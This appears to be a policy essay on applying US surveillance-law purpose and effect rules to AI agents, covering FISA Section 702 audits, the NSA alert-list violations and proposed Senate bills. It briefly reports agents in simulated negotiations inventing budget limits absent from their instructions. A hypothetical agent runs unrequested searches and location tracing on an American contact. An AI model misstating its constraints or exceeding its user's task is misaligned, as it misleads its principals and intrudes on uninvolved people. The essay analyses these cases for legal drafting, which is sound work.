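Even an audit of every logged search misses the searches that nobody logged, such as those FBI staff made with the filter that listed a target's contacts. Suppose that in one year staff run 5,000 logged searches, of which 98.5% comply, and 5,000 unlogged ones, of which 80% comply. The auditors would report a compliance rate of 98.5%, but the rate for all 10,000 searches would be 89.25%.

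The 80% figure is invented, and the true rate might be higher or lower depending on the test used. The National Security Division thought most searches made with the FBI's filter would have met the legal standard, because they only narrowed a search staff had already run. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal for the same reason. But the searches that picked out an American probably lacked the approval and written reason that RISAA requires. If none of the 5,000 unlogged searches complied with every rule, the overall rate in the example would be 49.25%. Nobody can calculate the real rate without records of the filter's use.

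Mislabeled queries are another gap, because the audit of every U.S. person query covers only those the FBI has labeled as such. In reviews of 18 field offices and one headquarters division, the department's lawyers examined 10,667 queries that employees had labeled as being about foreigners. They found that 64 (0.6%) were about Americans, and that employees had run 57 of those without the required approval. One employee who relied on outdated guidance made many of the errors, so the rate may not apply to the whole bureau.

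The audits may also have missed problems at other agencies. According to EPIC, the FISC's unreleased opinion of March 2026 describes "major compliance problems", but outsiders cannot yet tell whether those problems affect the searches counted in the published rates.

### The missing estimate

A perfect targeting score would not show how many Americans' messages an agency had collected. Suppose two agencies each choose 1,000 foreign targets without a mistake, so both score 100%. If each of the first agency's targets writes to a different American, and each of the second's writes to fifty different Americans, the first agency collects messages from 1,000 Americans and the second from 50,000.

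Members of Congress have been asking since 2011 how many people in the United States have had their communications reviewed under the 2008 law that created Section 702. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked the Director of National Intelligence that July, and the director's office replied that it was not reasonably possible to identify the number. In 2012 the senators asked the inspectors general of the NSA and the intelligence community for an estimate. The reply was that the work would exceed the capacity of the NSA inspector general's office, take resources from the agency's mission, and itself violate Americans' privacy.

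Members of the House Judiciary Committee from both parties asked again in 2016. At his confirmation hearing in 2017, Dan Coats, the incoming Director of National Intelligence, said he would try to get the number. That June he told senators that the NSA had made great efforts but that an accurate count remained infeasible. He said it would require analysts to leave other work and investigate people they otherwise had no interest in.

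The privacy objection to the count has some force, because an email address does not reveal its owner's nationality and an analyst might have to research a stranger to classify one message. But a random sample would limit this intrusion, and NSA staff already classified a sample by hand for the FISC in 2011. In 2015 a coalition of civil-liberties groups told the director's office that a limited, one-time review with proper safeguards would benefit privacy overall, so it is odd for the government to refuse the count on privacy grounds.

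The accuracy objection is weaker, because a rough estimate would still be useful. Suppose reviewers took a random sample of 10,000 stored messages, identified an American in 800 and could not classify another 1,500. The share involving Americans would be between 8% and 23%, with sampling error adding less than one percentage point at either end. Even that wide range would show whether the agencies held Americans' messages in the thousands or the millions. Repeating the exercise each year could reveal a large change.

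Other methods would require less reading. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the NSA count the phone calls it collected in which one caller was in the United States, and the internet messages from upstream collection that began or ended there. Software could do much of this with country codes and network addresses, but it would measure location rather than citizenship, so it would miss Americans abroad and count foreign tourists in the United States.

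In 2022 Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, computer scientists at Princeton, proposed a way to use the information that email and phone companies hold about their customers. The companies would encrypt lists of accounts they believed belonged to people in the United States, and the agency would encrypt the addresses in its data. Their computers would then jointly calculate the overlap without revealing either side's data to the other. Analysts would not have to research strangers, but the method would need the companies' cooperation, and its accuracy would depend on how well the companies knew where their customers lived.

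### Did oversight change behavior?

The audits are better evidence that the FBI's conduct improved than that its motives were good. Of the queries the Justice Department reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the first year under RISAA. The department's inspector general credits several reforms, including written reasons and attorney approval, but did not try to separate their effects because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years.

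The earlier rates are also less reliable because they came from samples of field offices, where one person could change the result. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of the FBI's sampled queries broke a rule, but without one analyst's mistakes the figure would have been 1.61%.

Batch jobs, which run many searches at once, provide the strongest evidence. Reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. After the FBI began requiring an attorney's approval for every batch job in September 2023, the inspector general found only two searches that failed the legal standard. At first this was partly because staff had almost stopped running batch jobs. But batch searches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff still report only a few violations. Approval therefore seems to have improved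 the searches as well as reducing their number.

The effect of requiring the deputy director's approval for sensitive queries is harder to judge, because the FBI records only the requests he grants. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several, sometimes because a less intrusive method was available. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The inspector general recommended recording refusals too, but the FBI declined, saying this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. A simple spreadsheet would probably be enough, and it would help show whether the approval was a real check.

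The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff and several of the inspector general's witnesses worry that the oversight may also have discouraged proper searches. Some requests for sensitive queries waited weeks or months for an answer. Such a delay could matter if the search would have revealed a plot, but a compliance rate doesn't measure it because the rate covers only searches that were run.

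The evidence for this effect is still limited. One midsized field office has required written reasons and an attorney's approval for all its Section 702 searches since 2023, even those about foreigners. Staff there said the work was manageable and they liked having a record to protect them. U.S. person queries also increased in 2025, which suggests that employees have not given up on searching, although it does not show that they run every search they should.

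Just Security argues that a warrant requirement would solve the problem, since an agent with a weak case would risk only a judge's refusal and the FBI could drop some of its internal checks. That might reduce the fear of punishment but not necessarily the paperwork, because applying to a court usually takes more work than filling out a form for the office attorney.

The Justice Department has also heard anecdotally that some FBI staff now read through Section 702 messages by hand instead of searching them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff mention this as a possible inefficiency, but it also affects privacy. An employee who scrolls through a foreign target's mailbox may read messages from dozens of Americans without running a U.S. person query. If this is common, the FBI's reading of Americans' messages has fallen by less than its U.S. person queries have.

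## Whose purpose counts when software does the searching

An FBI employee who reads a target's mailbox by hand chooses which messages to open, but an analyst who gives an AI system a broad task may never see the hundreds of searches it runs. A purpose rule depends on somebody's aim, and it is unclear whose aim matters when no person picked the search terms. The NSA faced a simple version of this problem in the 2000s with software that only compared phone numbers.

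### The alert list

In May 2006, the FISC began ordering phone companies to give the NSA daily copies of their call records, which show who called whom but not what they said. Nearly all the records concerned people nobody was investigating. The court therefore let the NSA search the records only with a phone number for which there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to one of the groups its order covered. If the number belonged to an American, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities the First Amendment protects.

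The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the incoming call records and notified staff of any match. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) noted in an order of 2 March that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met the suspicion standard by that January. The software had been making unapproved comparisons daily since the program began.

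The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) explains how the NSA had justified this internally. When an approved number produced a match, the software traced that number's contacts through the stored records. When an unapproved number matched, the software only alerted staff that it might deserve a closer look. The NSA did not regard the initial matching as a query. It read the court's restriction as covering only "archived data", meaning records already in its analytical databases, whereas the software checked records as they arrived.

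The court found this hard to believe. The NSA decided when to archive the records, so its reading would have made compliance "merely optional". The judge suspected that the agency had handled the records like those it collected under its own authorities, where the court's rules did not apply.

As far as the orders show, everyone involved was looking for terrorists, so a ban on searching the records for an improper purpose would have allowed every one of these comparisons. The rule the NSA broke set a factual condition that each number had to meet, whatever the motive for the search. But this rule also failed for more than two years, because the people applying it did not think the software's comparisons counted as access.

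The court tried to find out who was responsible. In its *Order Regarding Preliminary Notice of Compliance Incident Dated January 15, 2009* (2009), it referred to an apparent "flagrant violation" and asked for the name and title of every official who had known that the list contained unreviewed numbers. The judge was considering contempt proceedings. The answers suggested that confusion was to blame more than any one official. In May 2006, an NSA lawyer had approved procedures that showed, on a close reading, that the list mixed approved and unapproved numbers. Three months later, the agency told the court that every foreign number on the list met the standard, and its later reports repeated the error. The NSA said that no single person had fully understood the system.

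Analysts also searched the records by mistake. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard, "without being aware they were doing so". The NSA changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access to the call records, but two analysts later searched with another 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009, the agency discovered a second automated tool that had been making unapproved searches since 2006. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the collection continue but required the government to ask permission for each intelligence search, except in emergencies, until it could show that it would follow the rules.

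### An agent run on case A

An AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal, makes far more decisions than the alert list did. Suppose the analyst in case A works at the FBI, which has the strictest search rules, and uses an agent with access to Section 702 email and the bureau's purchased phone-location records. The analyst asks it to map the arms broker's contacts and write a short profile of each. One of the forty American contacts is a translator in Denver. The example is invented, and what a real log contains would depend on how engineers had built the system.

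| Step | Whose purpose could a reviewer test? | Is it a query under Section 702? | What might the log show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst gives the instruction | The analyst's | Not yet | The instruction |
| The agent retrieves the broker's email | The analyst's | Yes, about a foreigner | The broker's address |
| The agent searches the other stored email for each contact | The analyst's, though the analyst chose none of the names | Yes, and apparently a U.S. person query for each American | The names, but perhaps no label showing who is American |
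| The agent matches contacts' phone numbers to the bought location records | The analyst's, or that of the official who connected the data | No, because the rules do not cover bought data | Perhaps only that the agent opened the file |
| The agent concludes that the translator is short of money and has met the broker | Nobody's in particular | No | The finished profile, perhaps without the reasoning |
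| The agent runs more searches about the translator | The analyst's, who may not know about them | Yes | The search terms |

The searches for contacts are the easiest to classify. FISA's definition of a query does not depend on who chose the search terms, and the Justice Department's view of the FBI's filter supports this reading. Following the rules is difficult because the analyst needs written facts and an attorney's approval before each search for an American, but does not know the forty names when the task begins.

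The agent could stop after reading the broker's mailbox, list the American contacts and wait for an attorney to approve the next searches. This would be slower, but it would keep a person involved in choosing which Americans to look up. The agent could also write the justifications itself. If it wrote "in contact with a foreign target" forty times, an auditor could check whether the contact occurred but would not learn anyone's purpose.

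The location records create the same kind of gap as the NSA's distinction between archived and incoming data. The analyst never asked where the translator had been. The official who connected the records to the agent may have done so for other investigations, without having heard of the translator. Both had proper purposes, but the profile still contains a year of the translator's movements.

The final searches, about the translator alone, make a purpose rule much harder to enforce. If a human analyst kept returning to one American's messages, an investigator could treat this as evidence that the analyst was interested in the American all along. An agent may produce the same pattern only because the translator's email contained the most information about the broker. Courts and auditors infer purpose from what people do, and that inference is weaker when a person chooses the goal and software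 chooses the steps.

### Tracing the purpose back to people

One answer is to treat the AI agent as an extension of its user. Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar approach in *The Phantom Agent*, using agency law, which holds employers responsible for what their employees do within the scope of their work. They argue that someone who gives an AI system a broad mandate, such as negotiating the best available terms, accepts more of the risk of what it does.

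They also tested how agents behave under such mandates. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a working web service while the researchers' software introduced faults such as missing components and blocked files. The agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never substituted a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licenses, agents claimed budget limits that did not appear in their instructions. These were small tests in artificial settings, but they suggest that a reviewer who knows a user's goal can predict rather little about the steps an agent will take.

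Agency law would make the FBI answerable for the searches about the translator whether or not anyone at the bureau wanted them. It helps less in applying a purpose rule, which depends on what somebody wanted. If the analyst's purpose extends to everything the software agent does, all the searches about the translator become part of a legitimate study of a foreign arms broker, and the rule permits them.

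Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, spreads responsibility more widely. On this account, an AI system's output reflects the intentions of the people who set its training objective, trained it, deployed it, gave it instructions and monitored the results. Each is responsible according to how specific their intention was and how far they could foresee the harm. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose manufacturer chooses the odds but not which number comes up.

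An agency that deploys a contact-mapping agent similarly chooses, within limits, how often Americans will appear in the maps. In case A, the official who gave the agent the location records may bear more responsibility for the translator's profile than the analyst who typed one sentence. That seems right, and a rule that covered only the user would not account for it. But a rule that bases responsibility on what people could foresee is closer to a knowledge or negligence rule than to a purpose rule.

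Hilbert acknowledges that responsibility is hard to divide when many people build one system, and that fault is hard to prove inside an opaque model. One proposed remedy is to presume that a system was defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company proves otherwise. This could help someone who sues over a chatbot's medical advice, but probably not the translator in Denver, who will probably never learn that the profile exists.

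### Defining intent for algorithms

Another option is to look for intent in the software itself. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) adapts definitions from criminal law so that a court could apply them without deciding whether a machine has a mind. Under its definitions, an algorithm directly intends a result if it has other options, can recognize the result, can foresee that its action might cause the result, and aims at it. It also directly intends any step necessary to achieve its aim.

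A side effect counts as "obliquely" intended, a status roughly equal to knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*, if it is almost certain to follow. Ashton's example is a person who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths are far from certain when the person plants the bomb, because it may well fail, but they are almost certain if the plan succeeds, which is enough for oblique intent. More generally, the test can be met when P(*X* | *Y*), the probability of the side effect *X* given the intended result *Y*, is close to 1, even if P(*X*) is low.

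In case A, this means an agent with only a one-in-five chance of finishing the map would still obliquely intend to profile Americans, because a finished map of this broker's contacts would almost certainly include some. Whether the agent directly intends the profiles depends on whether they are necessary steps toward the map, so it is still hard to tell means from side effects, even with a formal definition.

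Ashton also allows a court to infer an aim if the algorithm could have acted in a way that was less likely to cause the result. An agent that could have masked the Americans' names, but did not, would have aimed at naming them. On this test, most avoidable and foreseeable by-products would count as intended. Ashton thinks courts already reason this way about people, but the example, someone firing a loaded gun at another person's head, is much clearer than a contact map. An agency that agreed not to "intentionally" surveil Americans would hardly expect the word to cover so much. But the related *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) warns that under a narrow definition, unacceptable outcomes can count as unintended side effects.

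Investigators can sometimes look inside software to see what an algorithm predicted, which they cannot do with a person. But Ashton notes that some algorithms choose actions without explicitly predicting the results. *Operational Agency* (2026) instead proposes treating the objective a developer trained the system to pursue as direct evidence of purpose. This makes sense for software built to do one thing, such as flagging protesters. But the training objectives of a general-purpose language model, such as predicting the next word and pleasing human raters, provide very little evidence of purpose, because they are the same whether an analyst later asks it to map an arms broker's contacts or to plan a holiday.

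A purpose rule may not work at all if nobody can show that an algorithm has a purpose. Ashton, drawing on work by Yavar Bathaee, discusses offenses that depend on the actor's reasons, such as placing a market order to mislead other traders. Some constitutional claims also require proof of a discriminatory purpose, as in *Feeney*, and may fail at the outset if an algorithm made the decision. The ban on reverse targeting also depends on purpose. If an agent chose the foreign accounts to target, an investigator might find no reason in the legal sense, and therefore no violation.

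### Dropping intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should stop looking for AI programs' actual intentions, because the programs have none. Instead, they suggest, courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, even where the law would require a human actor to have purpose or knowledge.

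Ayres and Balkin argue mainly that tests of subjective intent exist largely to protect human freedom. The US Supreme Court, for instance, requires prosecutors to show that a person accused of making online threats understood that the words could frighten someone, partly so that other people are not afraid to speak. A program has no freedom to protect and cannot be afraid. Ayres and Balkin add that people generally should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

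That last principle would be useful in intelligence work. If a human assistant would need approval to look up the translator, the agent should need it too. Under the paper's copyright proposal, an AI company would keep a legal defense against infringement claims only if it took reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as installing and updating filters. An agency could similarly have to show that it had tested its agent on realistic mailboxes and masked Americans' identities by default before it could call the remaining profiles incidental.

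The presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions is harder to defend in this setting. It would turn a ban on intentional surveillance into a ban on foreseeable surveillance, and the Pentagon did not agree to that broader ban in its contract with OpenAI. The Supreme Court did not let a similar presumption decide *Feeney*. A legislature could adopt the presumption openly, but a court that read it into an existing rule would be changing the rule.

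Reasonable care also depends heavily on who decides what is reasonable. In *Scott*, the wiretap case in which agents made no real effort to avoid irrelevant calls, the objective test helped the government. Ayres and Balkin use defamation and copyright as examples, where the injured party usually discovers the harm and can challenge the defendant's precautions in public court. For a classified AI agent, the agency would write the standard, and a court might hear only the government's account of whether the agency had met it.

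A defender of purpose rules might point out that intent tests in surveillance law exist mainly to let agencies collect valuable intelligence without breaking the law whenever an American appears in it, rather than to protect analysts' freedom. A standard of reasonable care can also allow this incidental collection, provided the agency could not reasonably have avoided it.

### What a supplier can see and stop

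OpenAI keeps control of the safety software around its system, and that software can presumably examine an analyst's instructions and the agent's answers, but these would not reveal much about purpose. The instruction in case C, the pretext for reading a lawyer's mail, could look the same as the one in case A, since both ask about a foreigner's correspondence. Any evidence of the real reason is more likely to be in targeting records and case files, which the company would not normally see.

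The software would also struggle to identify Americans, because the agency may keep information about people's nationality in a database the model cannot reach. Because the work is secret, only employees with security clearances could examine a suspicious request, and they could not freely ask outside experts whether it broke the contract. Where the government runs a model on its own systems, the company may see nothing, as the California court found with Anthropic's Claude.

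Rules about conduct are easier to build into software than rules about intent. An agent could refuse to open purchased location records for a contact-mapping task, or wait for an attorney's approval before searching with an identifier that the agency has marked as American. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents that themselves obey human laws. Such an agent could check whether a required approval exists, but to follow a ban on intentional surveillance, it would have to guess why the analyst wanted the contact map. It would also have no reason to withhold by-products that the law allows.

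NSPM-11 bars suppliers from blocking systems the military depends on, which complicates even these simple controls. A model that declines one search but answers others has arguably not prevented the use of the system, though the memorandum does not settle the point. A cautious supplier might let the agency operate the block, but the agency could then remove it. Alternatively, the software could let the search proceed and report it to an agency lawyer or inspector general. This would fit the memorandum better, but it would reveal a breach only after the agent had read the messages.

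### Judging the answer instead of the user

AI companies have faced a similar choice in deciding which requests from the public their models should refuse. OpenAI used to train its models to judge from a request whether the user meant harm, and to comply or refuse accordingly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why the company changed this for GPT-5. The earlier model o3 had fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious-sounding words, although the answer was equally dangerous in both cases.

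The new method trains the model by rewarding each answer according to its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both scored from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer earns no reward, however helpful it is. If a full answer would be dangerous, the model can still earn a reward by giving general information or suggesting a safer alternative. An answer's safety depends largely on whether it would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model no longer has to decide first whether the user is honest.

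The researchers compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, which may explain some of the gain. A cleaner comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method improved safety on ambiguous requests and left it about the same on malicious ones overall, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

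OpenAI kept a limited role for intent. If a user openly states a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information that it would give anyone else. Harmful intent can make the rule stricter, but good or unclear intent does not make a dangerous answer acceptable. In case A, the same approach would have the agent produce the map with labels such as "U.S. contact 14" and leave out the translator's finances, whatever the analyst's reason for asking.

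The method has limits even for the public. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on matched versions of a task that differ in apparent intention, found that good average scores can hide inconsistent behavior. Some models changed their response after a minor rewording, and others gave abstract answers that were still unsafe. Small error rates also matter at an agency's scale. If ten thousand analysts each mapped a mailbox with forty American contacts, and the agent left only 2% of them unmasked, the maps would identify 8,000 Americans.

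Surveillance is also a harder case because the danger of an answer depends more on who receives it. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous for almost anyone to have, while an American's profile may be necessary in one investigation and an abuse in another. Under OpenAI's public rules, models must not help locate or disclose other people's private information, and an intelligence agency would need to relax that rule for much of its ordinary work. Checking the finished answer also comes too late to stop the earlier steps. An agent that masks the translator's name in the map may already have searched the translator's email and traced a year of the translator's movements.

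## Effect-based and mixed wording: strengths, costs and drafts compared

Under an effect-based rule, nobody has to decide whose purpose an AI agent serves. In case A, an agent maps a foreign arms broker's contacts and profiles forty Americans. The rule would apply whether the profiles resulted from the analyst's instruction, an engineer's design or searches the software selected. The obvious objection is that the rule would also apply if nobody could have prevented the profiles.

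### The case for effect rules

Effect rules cover by-products, which are numerous. Goitein, extrapolating from the volume in 2011 and the later growth in targets, estimated in January that agencies now collect close to a billion communications a year under Section 702 and store several billion. Millions of them probably involve Americans. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that using language models on such material erodes the rules that protect Americans. A limit on the profiles themselves would apply even if the collection was lawful and the analyst had no improper intent.

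An effect-based limit can also apply whichever legal authority an agency uses to get information. Goitein warned senators that if Congress tightened a single statute, the government could switch to a more permissive one or buy the same information from data brokers. Patel (2026) adds in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's commercial language models are a powerful surveillance tool that it could use against Americans. If a rule counts profiles from any source, an agency cannot avoid it by switching sources.

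Effect-based wording also makes proof simpler, because an auditor can sample the software's output and count the Americans in it without asking what anyone intended.

Effect rules also give the operator a reason to prevent harm. Under a purpose rule, an agency with an acceptable purpose has no legal reason to mask Americans' names, even if it could do so easily. The FBI's searches for Americans fell steeply after it changed a default setting and restricted batch jobs, which suggests that the people who design a system often control the results more than the people who use it. Economists who study accident law similarly point out that a duty to take care encourages people to do a dangerous thing carefully, while liability for every accident also encourages them to do it less often.

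That argument works better for companies than for agencies. A company that pays for accidents saves money by avoiding them, but an agency pays with public money. The penalty would have to be something officials care about, such as losing access to the system or explaining each breach to Congress.

### Objections and replies

Analysts cannot foresee some results. For example, a contact they profile may have a Beirut address and a Lebanese phone number but turn out to be an American citizen.

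But agencies can often predict totals, and plan for them, even when they cannot predict individual cases. If one in ten contacts in similar mailboxes has been American, a mailbox with 400 contacts should contain about forty Americans. If only chance affected the number, it would fall between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time, but real mailboxes vary more. A rule can also require deletion and a report after every breach but punish only carelessness or bad intent.

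Drafters of weapons rules already write limits based on effects. The *HALO Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, defines an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The bill would require the Pentagon to monitor its autonomous weapons to avoid such engagements, and would hold a named commander accountable however much the AI contributed. A ban on intentionally hitting bystanders would not address most of the worry, which is about hitting them by mistake.

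The government has objected to counting Americans on privacy grounds, because analysts would have to research strangers. Measuring the effect on Americans raises the same objection, but a rule about totals largely avoids it. Suppose tests show that a program flags 90% of the Americans in a mailbox and wrongly flags 5% of the foreigners. It flags 54 of the broker's 400 contacts. If none of them were American, it would flag about 20. Each American raises the expected number of flags by 0.85, so the best estimate is (54 − 20) / 0.85 = 40 Americans. Someone must still establish the nationality of the people in the test sample, but one sample can serve for many similar mailboxes. The method would not settle a dispute about a single person.

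The objection that effect-based rules can block useful work is harder to answer. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, asks about a dataset showing where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing. An effect-based rule without exceptions could forbid compiling it, which would make it harder to avoid killing them. A drafter can handle this case by allowing records that protect life, or records without names, since a planner needs to know which buildings to avoid, not who lives in them. But someone has to foresee the need for each exception.

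Some evidence suggests that limits on the use of Americans' data would sacrifice less intelligence value than the government suggests. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2023 report in which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that agencies had not shown that warrantless searches for Americans had "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall". But that finding concerns searches. When analysts map a foreign broker's network, an American's message may be essential for understanding it, and a strict limit could discourage them from drawing the map at all.

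An effect-based rule must also define the effect, and "surveillance" is a poor term for it. Wittes points out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. A broad reading includes filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon and comparing their faces with pictures of known terrorists. If the term covers only communications, it leaves out a secret database of medical records. Wittes suggests limiting it to covert, bulk acquisition of Americans' data without a warrant or similar legal process, where the government intends to collect data on many Americans.

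That definition would allow all three test cases. In cases A and C, the AI system analyzes messages the agency has already acquired. In case B, the agency buys phone-location data to study a foreign port, and nobody intends to collect data on Americans. Wittes deliberately excludes analysis because he thinks Anthropic should keep its model from spying on Americans, not regulate how the government handles lawfully acquired data. Excluding analysis is a weakness because AI changes analysis more than it changes collection.

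A drafter can avoid the word by describing the product instead. A bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand defines a "persistent person-centric analytic product" as a dossier, watchlist, score, profile or similar record organized mainly around an identifiable individual. A reviewer could recognize such a record on a screen. Lawyers would still argue about whether a spreadsheet with one row per contact qualifies, but they could do so before signing, whereas disputes about intention come after the event and usually in secret.

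People can stay below a threshold by splitting their work. If the limit is ten Americans a month, four analysts can profile ten each. American banking law partly addresses the same problem by requiring banks to add together a customer's cash transactions on the same day and report totals above $10,000. A surveillance rule could likewise add together the work of every analyst over a year, which would stop most splitting without any inquiry into motive. But Congress also made it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports, which suggests that a numerical limit on surveillance may also need a rule about purpose.

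### The EU's "objective, or the effect"

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it is relevant to intelligence work only as a model of wording. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behavior. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

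A regulator who can show the distorting effect does not have to prove that anyone aimed at it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 mostly remove the requirement of intention that the word "purposefully" seems to impose. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody planned the manipulation, for example because the system learned manipulative techniques from its training data. Under the act's preamble, a regulator also does not have to show an intention to cause significant harm. The preamble does not allow intent to be presumed, however, when the distortion comes from outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control.

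OpenAI's clause could borrow this wording and say that the system shall not be used "with the objective, or the effect, of" surveilling U.S. persons. "Objective" would cover case C, in which an analyst names a foreign client as the target in order to read an American lawyer's mail, and "effect" would cover the contact map and the port data. The EU's drafters could include "effect" without banning much of advertising because they also required significant harm, which excludes trivial cases. A surveillance clause would need a similar threshold. If it applied only to effects, deliberately surveilling even one American would still be a breach.

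### Purpose with proportionality in Executive Order 14086

President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 combines the forms differently. It lists twelve legitimate objectives for signals intelligence, such as countering terrorism and weapons proliferation. It also forbids, among other things, collection "for the purpose of" suppressing dissent, restricting the right to a lawyer or disadvantaging people because of their religion.

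An activity with a permitted purpose must also be necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority, and it must be proportionate. Officials judge proportionality by weighing the priority's importance against the effect on people's privacy, whatever their nationality. The order also requires agencies to prefer targeted collection to bulk collection.

Under a proportionality test, an agency must weigh the intrusion against the objective, which a bare purpose rule does not require. Studying an arms broker is a permitted objective, but the agency in case A would also have to consider whether the study justified forty named profiles when masked ones would do. However, the order sets no number, and the agency does the balancing itself. A special court can review complaints, but only those that arrive through designated foreign governments, so it is of little use to a translator in Denver.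 The order also covers only signals intelligence, so it presumably excludes the purchased records in case B.

### Bills on AI and domestic surveillance

Several members of Congress have proposed limits on the Pentagon's use of AI since its dispute with Anthropic began. The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March, bars the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". This conditional conduct rule applies to data from any source, including purchased data and intercepted mail.

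In case B, the department would have no individual basis for tracing each phone home from the port, so the software would break the rule. In case A, the department would need a basis for each contact living in the United States. Emails from a supplier about a shipment might provide one, but emails from a dentist would not. The bill protects people in the United States, so it covers foreign tourists there but not Americans abroad. It also does not define "legal basis", which an agency lawyer might stretch to include a general authority to gather foreign intelligence.

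The bill's next sentence is much weaker. It forbids using AI "solely for the purpose of" monitoring activities that the First Amendment protects, so the ban would not apply if the monitoring had any second purpose. Slotkin's bill at least allows no waiver of its surveillance limits, although the Defense Secretary could waive its limits on autonomous weapons.

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) is worded as a purpose rule but would often work as a conduct rule. It bars the Pentagon from using AI on information about a U.S. person in the United States "for the purpose of" six activities, including tracking the person, analyzing their associations and creating a dossier. An analyst could hardly do any of these things without having the purpose of doing them. The analyst in case A, for example, asked for a profile of every contact, including the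 Americans. An agency could still argue that the purpose was to profile contacts, not Americans, so the bill would be clearer if it simply banned creating the dossier.

The bill has exceptions for cybersecurity, specific and credible threats to military personnel or facilities, and people who consent, but no general exception for foreign intelligence. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the bill could stop much of the agency's ordinary work on foreigners' American contacts. An "unless" clause allows activity that federal law expressly authorizes and a documented reason supports, but it comes at the end of the sixth item, on selecting people for investigation, and probably applies only to that item.

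Gillibrand's separate provision on purchased data depends on motive. It forbids analyzing such data with AI for the "primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections, so the ban would not apply to an agency whose purpose is to study a port. The procedural requirements are stronger. Before deploying AI for this kind of analysis of Americans, the Pentagon would need written approval from an official at least as senior as an under secretary. It would also have to test the system, keep logs and normally give Congress fifteen days' notice.

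An amendment proposed by Representative Valerie Foushee in the U.S. House would deny funds for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. It does not mention intent, but its scope depends on constitutional law. Courts have generally not required a warrant for incidental collection, so the amendment would probably not cover the contact map. It might cover purchased location records, depending on how courts applied the Fourth Amendment to them.

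The annual defense bill is the most likely route to a law. Slotkin told NOTUS that the March bill should become part of the Senate's base text (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee's draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, the same four verbs as in Slotkin's bill. But Liang reports that the draft mostly follows a different bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

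Because the phrase about the data's origin is missing, an agency could argue that analyzing records anyone can buy is not "monitoring". Without a condition such as an individualized legal basis, the ban would also stop a base commander from using AI to track an intruder, so officials would look for a narrow reading.

According to Liang, the House committee's version was less detailed and gave the Pentagon more discretion. In July, a vote to take up the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House had passed its own version by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares it with the Senate text. Negotiators were still working on the bill in November.

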